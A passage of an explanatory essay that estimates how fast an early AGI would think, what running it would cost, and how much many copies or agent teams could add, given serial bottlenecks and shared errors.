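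The arithmetic of whole projects supports the same conclusion. Suppose a project has ten parts and an AI does each of them acceptably 83 percent of the time. If its failures are independent, it will complete about 16 percent of projects, roughly Fable 5's score on the Remote Labor Index. But the same arithmetic implies that the period of poor work could end abruptly. At 95 percent for each part, the AI completes 60 percent of projects, and at 99 percent it completes 90 percent. A modest improvement in each step doesn't usually take an apprentice from failing at most jobs to succeeding at most of them.

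Employers can also divide the work differently. Barak expected companies to reorganise around AI's strengths, and cited translation services in which a computer writes the first draft and a human translator checks it. In the five-ability example, if a person does the office work and whatever has to be learned on the job, the AI's share reaches human level in year 5⅓ instead of year 10, but the person then limits how fast the work gets done. Genewein and colleagues expect cognitive tasks that still need humans to become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them too.

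Dividing work this way is difficult if nobody can predict where the AI will fail. A manager can give an inexperienced human the easy cases and keep the hard ones. But if a system can do graduate-level mathematics and still lose at tic-tac-toe, a task's difficulty for humans is a poor guide to whether the system will fail at it, so someone has to check the easy cases too or learn the system's weaknesses by experience. In some jobs, performance isn't the main obstacle. Barak thought that voters care more about whether a politician shares their values than about how clever the politician is, so a brilliant AI might not be elected.

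The reply fails altogether for work that doesn't use the weak abilities. Mathematicians can check the proof about prime gaps whether or not its author can run a shop. Similarly, an AI looking for a flaw in a piece of software needs to succeed only once, and its failed attempts use only computing time. In fields like these, an uneven AI can have superhuman effects long before it can do routine office work adequately.

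## How fast would it think?

Neurons in the human brain typically fire 1 to 100 times a second, while the clock that paces an AI chip's circuits ticks about a billion times a second. That is at least ten million times as often, and people often use this ratio as a rough guide to how much faster a machine could think. Yudkowsky and Soares give a more cautious estimate in their book. They allow a thousand chip operations for each firing of a neuron and still estimate that a machine would think 10,000 times faster than a person.

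If either figure were right, the limited-human view would be hopelessly wrong about speed. But both start from a bad comparison.

### Ticks are not thoughts

The AI researcher Ege Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, objected that nothing useful happens in one tick. On Nvidia's A100 chip, fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and fetching it from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. A neural network mostly multiplies large tables of numbers. Even the smallest of these multiplications takes the chip about 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 ticks, and one that uses the chip efficiently takes at least 100 microseconds. A large language model might do 200 multiplications in a row for each token, which would take 20 milliseconds at 100 microseconds each. The chip would then tick 28 million times per token, and the model would write about 50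 tokens a second.

Erdil also argued that 2024 models did not think faster than humans in any meaningful sense. On a common estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second. A leading model then needed 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations per token, so a computer with the brain's capacity could write 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. This argument is weaker because it is about how much the brain computes, not how quickly one step can follow another. The brain gets its capacity from billions of slow neurons working at once. If neurons had to do the model's 200 steps in order, at 10 milliseconds each, a token would take two seconds, a hundred times longer than on the chip.

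One reply to Erdil's post pointed out that a neuron firing isn't a unit of useful thought either. That is true, but it means both sides of the ratio are unreliable, so it isn't a good defense of the ratio.

The same commenter thought power density was a better argument. A desktop processor gives off around 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and the brain about a hundredth of a watt. Running a circuit faster takes more power, so the brain that evolution produced seems to run very slowly. The argument goes that if the brain's computation worked in silicon, it could run far faster by using more power. This does show that there is a lot of room for speed. But by Erdil's figures, an H100 chip uses 35 times as much power as a brain for about the same number of operations, so part of the extra power adds no computation. An operator can also use extra power to do more things at once, which doesn't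 make any single thought faster.

Others appealed to signalling speed. Signals travel far faster in silicon than in the brain, but the size of a data centre mostly cancels that advantage. One commenter proposed building a separate multiplying circuit for every weight in a model, so that no multiplication would have to wait for a free circuit. A model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as many of these circuits as an H100 has, and the commenter thought the result could run a million times faster than a brain. Erdil answered that a single chip with 10¹⁵ of these circuits would cover about two square kilometres. The time light takes to cross the chip would limit its clock to about 300,000 ticks a second, or 300 times the rate the commenter had assumed for the brain. The commenter replied that engineers would spread the circuits over thousands of small chips, but conceded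 that nobody would build the machine, because slower hardware shared by many users earns much more money.

A more modest prediction met less disagreement. One commenter predicted that AI would eventually do everything a company founder does, such as reading up on tax law or drafting a job advertisement, 10 to 100 times faster than a person, except when it had to wait for other people. Erdil said he would probably agree that some AI system could do any given task that much faster, though clock speeds would not be the reason.

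### One token at a time

A language model can't start on a token until it has finished the previous one, because each token depends on all the earlier ones. For every token, the chip also has to read the model's weights out of memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out how this limits speed. In the simplest case, with one chip and short conversations, the time per token is the larger of two quantities:

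- size of the weights in bytes ÷ bytes the chip can read per second
- 2 × number of weights × number of users ÷ operations the chip can do per second

An H100 running a model with 70 billion one-byte weights must read all of them to produce a token. It can read 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so this takes about 21 milliseconds and limits each user to 47 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one user's token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the chip can use the same reading of the weights to produce the next token for about 300 users without slowing down. Adding more users than that slows the output for everyone.

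It is harder for users to share a chip when their conversations are long, because the chip has to read stored data about each user's whole conversation as well as the weights. For the model Mistral Large 2, a 100,000-token conversation adds 36 gigabytes of reading for each new token, so with more than about seven such users, the chip spends more time reading conversation data than weights.

An operator can also split the weights among several chips, which read their shares at the same time. But the chips then have to exchange results several times in every layer, and each exchange takes longer with more chips. In Erdil's simple model, the 70-billion-weight model runs fastest on 26 chips if each weight takes two bytes. For each token, reading the weights then takes about 1.6 milliseconds and exchanging results takes 2.6, which gives a speed of 234 tokens per second. On 100 chips, reading takes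 only 0.4 milliseconds but the exchanges take 5.8, so the speed falls to about 160. In 2022, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt calculated that an operator could keep quadrupling the speed by doubling the cost per token, but this works only if messages between chips arrive instantly.

As a rule of thumb, speed falls with the square root of a model's size, so a model with four times as many weights runs half as fast. The first AGI may be very large. But if a model writes 100 tokens a second, one 100 times its size would still write ten on the same hardware. That is about 450 words a minute, while people speak at about 150. An AGI slower than a person would therefore probably be slow because it needed a great many tokens, not because it produced each one slowly.

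One way around the limit is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The large model keeps the guesses that come before the first one to fail a statistical test, and replaces that one. Each possible output remains exactly as likely as if the large model had worked alone. If the large model accepts 80 percent of the guesses, this roughly doubles the speed of a 405-billion-weight model at about the same cost per token.

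Faster clocks are unlikely to help much. The highest standard clock rate of any production processor is 5.5 billion ticks a second, for an IBM chip from 2012, according to the forum post *Are speed superintelligences feasible for modern ML*. Erdil estimates that each new generation of Nvidia chips raises the speed available at a given cost by about 25 percent, so that speed doubles in about three generations.

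### Paying for speed

An operator can increase speed by serving fewer users at once and spreading the model over more chips, but each token then costs more. For the 405-billion-weight model at one byte per weight, Erdil calculates that a sensible commercial service would run at 61 tokens per second and cost $1.31 per million tokens. An operator who ignored cost could reach 122 tokens per second.

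AI companies now charge more for faster output. In February 2026, a faster mode of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost six times the normal price (Willison, 2026). By November, Anthropic was charging double for up to 2.5 times the speed (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). OpenAI also offers up to 2.5 times the speed on GPT-5.6 Sol for about double the standard price (OpenAI, *Fast mode for API Customers*).

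Different hardware can run a model much faster. Since August, OpenAI has offered selected customers the same model at up to 750 tokens per second, which OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes as up to 14 times the standard speed. The service runs on chips made by Cerebras, each from a whole silicon wafer that other manufacturers would cut into many chips. Cerebras (2026) explains that the weights sit in memory beside the calculating circuits, so they don't have to travel between chips. Each wafer holds a few of the model's layers and passes only its results to the next. Cerebras reports that the weights and their precision are unchanged, so customers get the same quality of thought at the higher speed.

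The wafer can read its memory about 6,000 times faster than an H100 can, but the model runs only 14 times faster on it than on OpenAI's standard service. This is partly because the standard service already splits the work among many chips, but the gap also shows that one component's speed is a poor guide to the speed of the whole system.

### What 100 tokens a second amounts to

At three quarters of a word per token, 100 tokens a second is 75 words a second, or 4,500 words a minute, which is 30 times the speed of human speech. The table gives the same conversion for some recent models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured the speeds of the two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra. The other speeds are OpenAI's own figures.

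| Model and service | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Multiple of human speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, fast mode | Over 50 | 2,250 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 | 2,800 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71 | 3,200 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fast mode | Over 80 | 3,600 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 103 | 4,600 | 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Up to 750 | 34,000 | 225 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Over 1,000 | 45,000 | 300 |

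Codex-Spark, the fastest, is a smaller model for programming that also runs on Cerebras chips, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* (2026). The measured speeds depend on settings and on how busy the service is. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* and *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* imply a 66 percent gain in speed between the two versions, though Franzen reports that Anthropic claimed at most 30 percent. The Astra figure comes from a Korean edition, *GPT-6 Astra (Max) 지능, 성능 및 가격 분석*.

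Comparing these models' output speed with human speech overstates how fast they think, because most of the words they produce are reasoning that comes before the answer. At its highest setting, Fable 5.2 takes 232 seconds to begin its answer, long enough to generate about 24,000 tokens of reasoning at 103 tokens a second. If the answer is then 300 words long, its overall rate, including the wait, is about 76 words a minute, half the speed of speech. But a person might need an hour of thought to give an answer as good, so the comparison can also understate the model's speed.

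A model that writes 30 times as fast as people speak is no faster than a person if it needs 30 times as many words to reach the same point. Models differ a lot in how many words they need. Artificial Analysis ranks Fable 5.2 as the most intelligent of the models it tests, but also as almost the slowest, taking 44 minutes per task. Fable 5.2 used 275 million tokens on the set of tests, against 73 million for the median model. On a separate set of coding tests in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1 while using fewer tokens than any other system.

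A model can become faster at a job without writing any faster. In OpenAI's simulations of the desktop tasks in OSWorld 2.0, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took about 75. Astra also succeeded more often. These results don't show how either model compares with a person, who might finish some of the tasks in much less than 40 minutes.

### Waiting for everything else

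Even a model that wrote infinitely fast would have to wait for other programs to run, for experiments to finish and for people to reply. According to Cerebras, Sol completed a sample of office tasks in law, finance and engineering 5.6 times faster on its chips than on OpenAI's standard service. On difficult exam questions, which involve less waiting, it was 6.9 times faster.

If the model wrote 14 times faster throughout the office tasks, a job that used to take 60 minutes must have been about 53 minutes of writing and seven minutes of everything else. The fast chips cut the writing to under four minutes but leave the other seven unchanged. Even infinitely fast chips would make the whole job only about nine times faster. These are a chip maker's own results, from tasks that a model can do mostly by itself.

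Suppose a job takes a person six hours, five of them thinking and one waiting for tests to run. An AI writes 30 times as fast as a person talks but needs ten times as many words, so it thinks three times as fast. It finishes in two hours and 40 minutes, a bit more than twice as fast as the person. On chips that are 14 times faster, the thinking takes seven minutes and the job takes 67. The AI now spends nine tenths of its time waiting, so thinking even faster would help little unless the tests get faster too.

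OpenAI reports that some of its researchers, who used to run one batch of experiments overnight, can now run several in a working day. This is possible only where the model spent most of the night generating text. Generating text faster doesn't shorten an experiment that consists of training another model for eight hours.

### Against the same clock

Whether an AI is better than a person can depend on how much time each is given. According to one commenter on Erdil's post, early chess programs had a chance against people only in quick games. In slow games, people used the extra time better, because they studied a few promising lines of play deeply while the programs searched through huge numbers of bad ones.

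Erdil used chess to answer the claim that AI has always been much faster than people at whatever it can do. In 1997 Deep Blue was about as strong as Kasparov, but it ran on a supercomputer. Programs on ordinary computers were rated 2400 to 2500, good enough to beat almost everyone but not the world's best. Erdil argued that they could have matched the best players if given far more time per move than their opponents. The other commenter doubted this, because computers then had so little memory that the extra time might not have helped.

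If Erdil is right, ordinary computers went through a period when they could play as well as a champion, but much more slowly. The limited-human view imagines the first AGI this way. People tend to forget such periods because they only call a task solved when a machine can do it in a reasonable time. But Erdil also saw some truth in the idea that these periods are short, because the amount of computation a program needs to compete with the best humans falls steeply around the time it catches up with them.

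### The very fast dog

Vinge's thousand-year dog is a reason not to rely too much on any of these figures. A faster mind does more of what it could already do. If nothing a dog's mind does leads towards algebra, running that mind a million times as fast won't lead there either.

This is convincing about dogs because more time doesn't give them the abilities they lack. A dog can't write down half an idea and come back to it, or learn from a book. An office clerk can do both, so with a library and a hundred years she could probably learn a great deal of mathematics that she couldn't in an ordinary lifetime, although she might not discover anything new. At most tasks, an AGI would be more like the fast clerk than the fast dog. But if its abilities are as uneven as those of current models, it could be like the dog at a few tasks. For example, GPT-4 couldn't tell when it had lost at tic-tac-toe,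 and playing faster would not have helped it learn.

Speed makes up for poor thinking when a mind has some chance of success and can recognise it. If each attempt at a problem has a 1 percent chance of working, 100 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance that at least one works, and 500 have a 99 percent chance. Extra attempts do not help if none has any chance of working, or if nobody can tell which one worked. Speed therefore helps a lot with proofs that a computer can check, but little with advice about a marriage. However, many slower copies could make independent attempts just as well.

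Speed can also beat intelligence in a contest. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on how quickly models could run, treats speed, accuracy and intelligence as partial substitutes. A robot hand with a fast enough camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors by watching which shape its opponent is forming, without understanding people. A trader who is a nanosecond faster may take most of the profitable trades. AlphaStar, an AI that played the strategy game *StarCraft*, could win partly by controlling its units faster than any human, so researchers limited its speed to make the contest fairer. These cases involve simple choices and quick results, whereas a company would gain little from choosing a factory site in a millisecond.

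The same essay lists ways to make models much faster, including shorter chains of thought and chips with one model's weights built permanently into the circuits. Together, by the essay's guess, these might cut the time to write a small program from 1.5 seconds to about 10 milliseconds. The essay says that probably no one would need this speed. No one has shown that all the savings would combine.

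The value of speed also depends on reliability. One commenter said in 2024 that running models faster was pointless because they would go badly wrong or get stuck in a loop within a few minutes. A model that can often work for hours without supervision gains much more from faster chips.

### How to measure it

To measure the speed of the first AGI, testers would have to give one copy of it and a skilled person the same jobs and time both until the work met the same standard. They should include time spent on corrections. If an AI writes a draft in one minute and a human editor spends two hours fixing it, the job took two hours and one minute. Testers should count separately the jobs that only the AI or only the person can finish. These jobs don't provide two completion times to compare, but leaving them out would make the AI look faster than it is.

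The testers should also record how much time the AI spent writing and how much it spent waiting. They could then repeat the jobs with the same weights on faster chips, as Cerebras has done, though without human workers for comparison. If the AI is slower than the person on ordinary chips but faster on chips its owner can afford, the limited-human view is right about its speed on the first day but soon becomes wrong. If the AI is still slower on the best chips available, and spends most of its time thinking rather than waiting, the limited-human view is right about speed.

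## How many copies could run, and would they add up?

An owner who can't make an AGI think faster can run more copies of it. The chips used to train a model can run tens of thousands of copies after training, according to the earlier estimate, but we can't tell from that number alone how much work the copies could do.

### A forecast for 2030

In 2023, shortly after GPT-4 came out, Steinhardt forecast what a leading language model would be like in 2030. He predicted that one copy would work about five times as fast as a person. The computation used to train the model would be enough for its copies to do 1.8 million years of work, measured at human speed, in 2.4 months. The copies could also learn in parallel, gaining 2,500 years of experience every day.

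Steinhardt started from GPT-3, which took 3.1×10²³ FLOP to train and takes 3.5×10¹¹ FLOP to produce a token. The computation used to train it could therefore have produced about 900 billion tokens. He assumed that people think at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute, so 900 billion tokens equal about 3,400 years of nonstop thinking.

For 2030, Steinhardt assumed a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, about 33,000 times as much as GPT-3's. A developer that uses its computation efficiently increases the size of the model and the amount of training text by the same factor, the square root of 33,000, or about 180. Each token then takes 180 times as much computation, so 33,000 times the total computation is enough for about 180 times as many tokens. GPT-3 was also four times too large for the amount of computation used to train it, and correcting that gives another factor of four. Multiplying 3,400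 years by 180 and by four gives about 2.5 million years. He lowered this to 1.8 million because developers might run short of good text, and gave a 50% chance that the true figure would be between 400,000 and 10 million.

A copy that works at five times human speed does a year's work in 2.4 months, so 1.8 million copies would finish the 1.8 million years of work in that time. The chips that trained the model could do that much computation in 2.4 months only if training took no longer than that. If training took 1.2 years, the longest that Steinhardt assumed, the work would also take 1.2 years unless more chips were added. The copies would run around the clock, whereas a full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. Matching the copies' output over 2.4 months would therefore take about 40 million employees, more than the number of software engineers in the world.

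The figure for learning comes from a million copies that each learn at human speed. Together they gain a million days of experience in one day, or about 2,700 years, which Steinhardt rounded down. The figure holds only if the copies can pool what they learn. He didn't picture them as fast people, though, because he expected them to fail at some things that people find easy, to wait for experiments like everyone else, and to need a human to reset or redirect them after several days' worth of human work.

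Parts of Steinhardt's forecast have come true early. The leading models of late 2026 write 2,800 to 4,600 words a minute, 7 to 12 times as fast as his thinking human, though they may also use more words. Training Grok 4 took about a twentieth of the 10²⁸ FLOP he assumed for 2030. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, which would close that gap in just over two years. In the earlier example of a model trained on ten trillion tokens, the chips that trained it could then generate 30 trillion, equivalent to about 114,000 years of nonstop human thinking. That output would have to grow about 16-fold to match the forecast.

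### If ability comes from thinking longer

Steinhardt counted a token from a model as equal to a token of human thought. The philosopher Toby Ord explained in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) why the first AGI might need far more tokens to do the same thinking. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that a developer could run millions of copies of a newly trained model. Ord pointed out that if a model's ability depends on doing 100 times as much computation on every task, the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks at once.

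Each task could also cost up to 100 times as much. Ord thought that the first human-level AI might therefore cost more than human labour for a while, giving people time to study it and show it to world leaders before it had much effect. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) report in *The Price of Progress* that OpenAI had already spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at full effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

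Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference improves a model about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training, so 100 times the inference is worth about 25 times the pre-training. A developer that uses 25 times the pre-training has 25 times as many chips and a model about five times as large, so it can run five times as many copies as before. A developer that uses 100 times the inference can run only a hundredth as many as before. Two equally capable AGIs could therefore differ 500-fold in how many copies their developers could run on the day they finished them.

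Developers can also use the extra inference during training, so that users don't have to pay for it each time. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. A neural network suggested promising moves, and a search procedure ran the network thousands of times to look ahead and find better moves than the network could find alone. The developers had the program play 25,000 games against itself using this search, trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen, and repeated the process. After each round, the network alone could do more of what had previously required a long search. If AGI is developed through a process like this, much of the computation behind its abilities will be done before anyone uses it.

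### Prices at the frontier and behind it

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that a new ability can be expensive at first but does not stay expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 percent of the problems in FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 did as well with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, but it did so in just eight months. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls five- to tenfold each year.

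Gundlach and colleagues found the same range in prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on a test, which accounts for models that have cheap tokens but use more of them. Better algorithms cut the cost about threefold a year, and the rest of the decline came from cheaper hardware and competition. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, but Epoch AI no longer considers that analysis good evidence, partly because it leaves out reasoning models.

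Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year over the same period. Matching last year's models gets cheaper, but the newest models get more expensive to run because they are larger and reason for longer. The first AGI will be one of the newest models, so its initial price will depend on the rising trend, and Ord may well be right about it. What happens in the following years will depend on the falling cost of abilities that already exist.

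Genewein and colleagues estimate more cautiously that costs fall fourfold each year. In their figures, hardware gives 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, and better algorithms cut the computation a task needs threefold. Together these would cut costs 4.5-fold, which they round down to four. At the rounded rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 after six years, about $15,000 after eight, and just under $1,000 after ten.

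At that rate, even an AGI that initially cost 200 times a worker's wage would match the wage in a little under four years. If the cost fell tenfold each year, it would take a little over two years.

Costs may fall more slowly than this. Much of the saving comes from training small models to imitate large ones, and Epoch AI warns that the small ones seem more brittle and do better on standard tests than in real work. Models below some size may be unable to do general work, however well they are trained. Genewein and colleagues add that in a contest, such as attacking and defending computer networks, cheaper AI may lead both sides to use more of it and to want the most advanced model, so their spending may not fall at all.

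### What a finished job costs

An hour of human thought is about 30,000 tokens at Steinhardt's rate. Generating them would cost about four cents at the $1.31 per million tokens that Erdil calculated for a model with 405 billion weights. If the model needs ten times as many tokens as a person to do the same thinking, the cost rises to about 40 cents.

Reading also costs money, and the model has to read documents, results from other programs and its own earlier work. In a customer-service pilot in Yang and Shi (2026), *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, an AI read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. At that ratio, if reading a token costs a tenth as much as writing one, the cost of the equivalent of an hour's thought rises to about $2.60, still less than almost any hourly wage in a rich country. An AI that made a hundred attempts at everything would cost about $260,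 more than the $200 or so an hour that a senior professional charges. These figures are rough, but they make both the cheap AGI and Ord's expensive one plausible.

They also leave out failure. Claude Fable 5 did acceptable work on fewer than one in six of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so a client would have to check more than six projects, on average, to get one acceptable result. If a professional charges $60 to check each project, checking costs about $380 per acceptable result, even if the AI is free. At a 90 percent success rate, it would cost about $67. For work that AI usually gets wrong, a higher success rate would save employers much more than cheaper tokens would.

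### How many minds fit on the world's chips

Nobody agrees on how much computation a mind needs. Suppose the world has the equivalent of 40 million H100 chips, as one forecast puts it for the end of 2026. If they did nothing else, they could run very different numbers of minds, depending on what counts as one:

| What counts as one mind | Chips for each | Number the world could run |
|---|---|---|
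| A detailed brain emulation | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| A leading language model with its chips to itself | 8 to 16 | 2.5 to 5 million |
| Anything that matches Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | About 1 | 40 million |
| One conversation with a model that holds 100 at once | 0.08 to 0.16 | 250 to 500 million |

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, counts in roughly the last of these ways, so one model acting as a virtual friend to each of a hundred people counts as a hundred minds. Shiller, of the research group Rethink Priorities, estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. He expects demand to limit the number more than computing power does.

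His digital minds need only some of the traits he lists, such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, so many would fall short of AGI. In his median case, most are companions, personal secretaries and characters in games. A virtual friend that chats for ten minutes a day does very little work, so even an accurate count of minds wouldn't measure the labour they could supply.

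### Dividing one job

Most jobs have at least some steps that have to wait for others, and in 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out how much this matters. If a fraction *f* of one worker's time goes on work that others could share, and *n* workers share it equally, the job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

Suppose a job takes one copy 100 hours, and 95 hours of the work can be divided among copies. A thousand copies finish that part in about six minutes, but the other five hours of work still take five hours. The whole job takes 5.1 hours, about 20 times faster than with one copy, and a million copies would hardly improve on this.

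| Share of the job that copies can divide | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |

In the 95 percent example, 999 of the copies have nothing to do for almost the whole five hours. Keeping that many office workers idle would be very expensive, but the owner of the software can shut down the idle copies and use their chips for another job, so much less is wasted. A faster copy also helps most during those five hours.

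In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson replied that people with more processors usually do a bigger job in the same time, rather than the same job sooner. If a team of *n* workers spends a fraction *g* of its time on work divided among them, it does (1 − *g*) + *g* × *n* times as much as one worker could in that time. With 1,000 copies and *g* at 95 percent, that is about 950 times.

Both formulas are right, but they give such different answers because they assume different jobs. A law firm with one copy might check a sample of its contracts, while a firm with a thousand could check all of them and compare each with every earlier version. The steps that have to happen in order, such as agreeing what to look for, take no longer than before. By Amdahl's measure, 99.995 percent of this larger job can be divided among the copies. Gustafson's reply therefore applies when there is more of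 the same work worth doing, but not when someone needs one particular proof by a deadline.

Neither formula counts the time workers spend communicating. Sotala expected copies that shared a goal to co-operate better than people do, but even willing copies have to read each other's messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates how many tokens a debate uses when every copy answers a question, reads all the other answers and answers again. If each prompt is as long as an answer, a debate between five copies uses as many tokens as 20 separate answers, and a debate between 30 copies uses as many tokens as 495 separate answers. Token use grows roughly with the square of the number of copies, so a large team has to limit who talks to whom.

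### Many agents against one

Several groups have tested whether teams of AI agents do better than a single agent. An agent here is a model that works through a task step by step, usually with tools such as a search engine. A fair test gives the team and the single agent the same amount of computation, because a team of four that uses four times as much might win for that reason alone.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising a team, with one to four agents. In some teams the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers together. In others they debated, reported to a co-ordinator, or did both. The results depended mostly on the type of task:

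| Task | One agent's success rate | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Research on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game *Minecraft* | 57% | 35% | 17% |

The financial questions were easy to divide among agents. One could read the news about a merger while another went through official filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. A single agent with the same budget covered less material. In *Minecraft*, an agent has to look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object, in that order. The teams split this into three assignments, two of which were pointless, and used up their budget on messages.

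From these results, Kim and colleagues derived a rule that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of tasks. If the rule held generally, extra copies would help less and less as models improved. Yang and Shi point out that the statistical effect behind the rule disappears under a stricter correction, and that its main validation used only 20 tasks per comparison. The office tasks in the table are also a small exception to the rule.

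Yang and Shi then tested the rule on customer service, in about 7,950 simulated conversations. Their team had one agent to talk to the customer, one to use the database and one to advise on company policy. Limited to the same number of output tokens, the team scored on average 28 points lower than a single agent. With no token limit, it at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. However, the agent in charge had never seen the descriptions of the database tools, and when the database agent was told to change records, it did not follow the order exactly about three quarters of the time. A better-designed team might have scored higher.

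A team's performance depends on its design. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, tested teams designed by software. These did worse than one model that answered several times and took the most common answer, even though some cost ten times as much. Teams designed by experts were more accurate than the software-designed ones and cost less.

Splitting a single line of reasoning among several agents usually seems to be a mistake. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that take several facts to answer. The single agent came first or tied for first at every reasoning budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too little for any of the systems to reason properly. Tran and Kiela's explanation is that an agent's message can't contain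 more information about the answer than the material it was written from. An agent that has all the material and uses it well therefore can't lose to one that sees only messages. But models often overlook things in very long texts, and then a team that sorts the material first can catch up.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi adds that discussion can supply new information only if the agents start with different evidence. Suppose three agents each know one of three hidden digits, each a zero or a one, and have to say whether the sum is odd. Knowing only one or two digits doesn't help, so the agents must combine all three. But when Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divided the evidence among agents in an experiment, those that debated did worse than random guessing among the four options, even though together they had the information they needed.

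These experiments give little evidence about how quickly a team finishes, and none about teams of thousands. An owner with spare chips might use five times as much computing to get an equally good answer in a fifth of the time. The large AI projects of 2026 also look more like the financial questions than like *Minecraft*. Genewein and colleagues mention one in which AI found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, then confirmed them and drafted repairs. Each copy can search one part of the code without waiting for the other copies.

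The 500,000-line program that AI translated into another programming language in under two weeks is a similar case. At ten tokens a line, writing it once takes about 5 million tokens, which a single copy of GPT-6 Astra could produce in 20 hours. Most of the two weeks presumably went on reading, testing and correcting. Copies can divide much of that work among themselves, because the old program already defines what each piece of the new one should do.

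### The same mistake many times over

A thousand copies of a model as capable as an average clerk are less varied than a thousand average clerks. The copies have the same weights, so if the model misunderstands a point of law, they all do. Their answers to the same question can still differ, because each copy picks its answer partly by chance from the same range of likely ones.

The copies can still get through a lot of work, such as reading a thousand contracts in an hour, although they may miss the same clause in all of them. Such shared errors undermine the idea that many mediocre copies can reach an excellent answer by voting.

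Suppose each copy answers yes-or-no questions correctly 78 percent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, a majority vote among a thousand copies would almost never be wrong. But suppose 80 percent of the questions are ones that each copy gets right nine times in ten, and the other 20 percent are misleading ones that each copy gets right only three times in ten. The average is still 78 percent, but the vote now gets nearly all of the first kind right and nearly all of the second kind wrong, so it scores about 80 percent. *Odds Law* (2026) proves in general that adding voters can't correct the cases in which most of the committee is wrong together.

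There is a simple formula for what a group like this is worth. If the correlation between two members' errors is *ρ*, then *n* members are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. At a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand copies are worth about ten.

Measured correlations can be much higher. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models to estimate quantities that nobody would know exactly, and collected 2.5 million answers. The correlation between two answers from the same model was typically about 0.9, which makes 30 copies equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 copies reduced the typical model's error by 1.7 percent, compared with the at least 74 percent expected if the answers to each question had scattered evenly around the truth.

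If the true figure is 1,000 and a model's answers cluster around 5,000, averaging more of them gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Asking thirty copies is therefore more like asking one person thirty times than asking thirty people. Psychologists have found that averaging one person's repeated guesses helps less than averaging guesses from different people.

These were small models with their reasoning modes switched off, and estimation is an unusual task. But the problem also appears in other tasks. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested copies of one model in Hanabi, a co-operative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. The copies misjudged a teammate together far more often than they would have by chance. This was mostly because some teammates were hard for any player to read, so the copies' shared weights were only part of the problem.

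Shared mistakes also limit the use of extra attempts, which help only if some can succeed where others fail. If a model solves the same 1 percent of problems on every attempt, a hundred attempts at each problem will still solve only that 1 percent.

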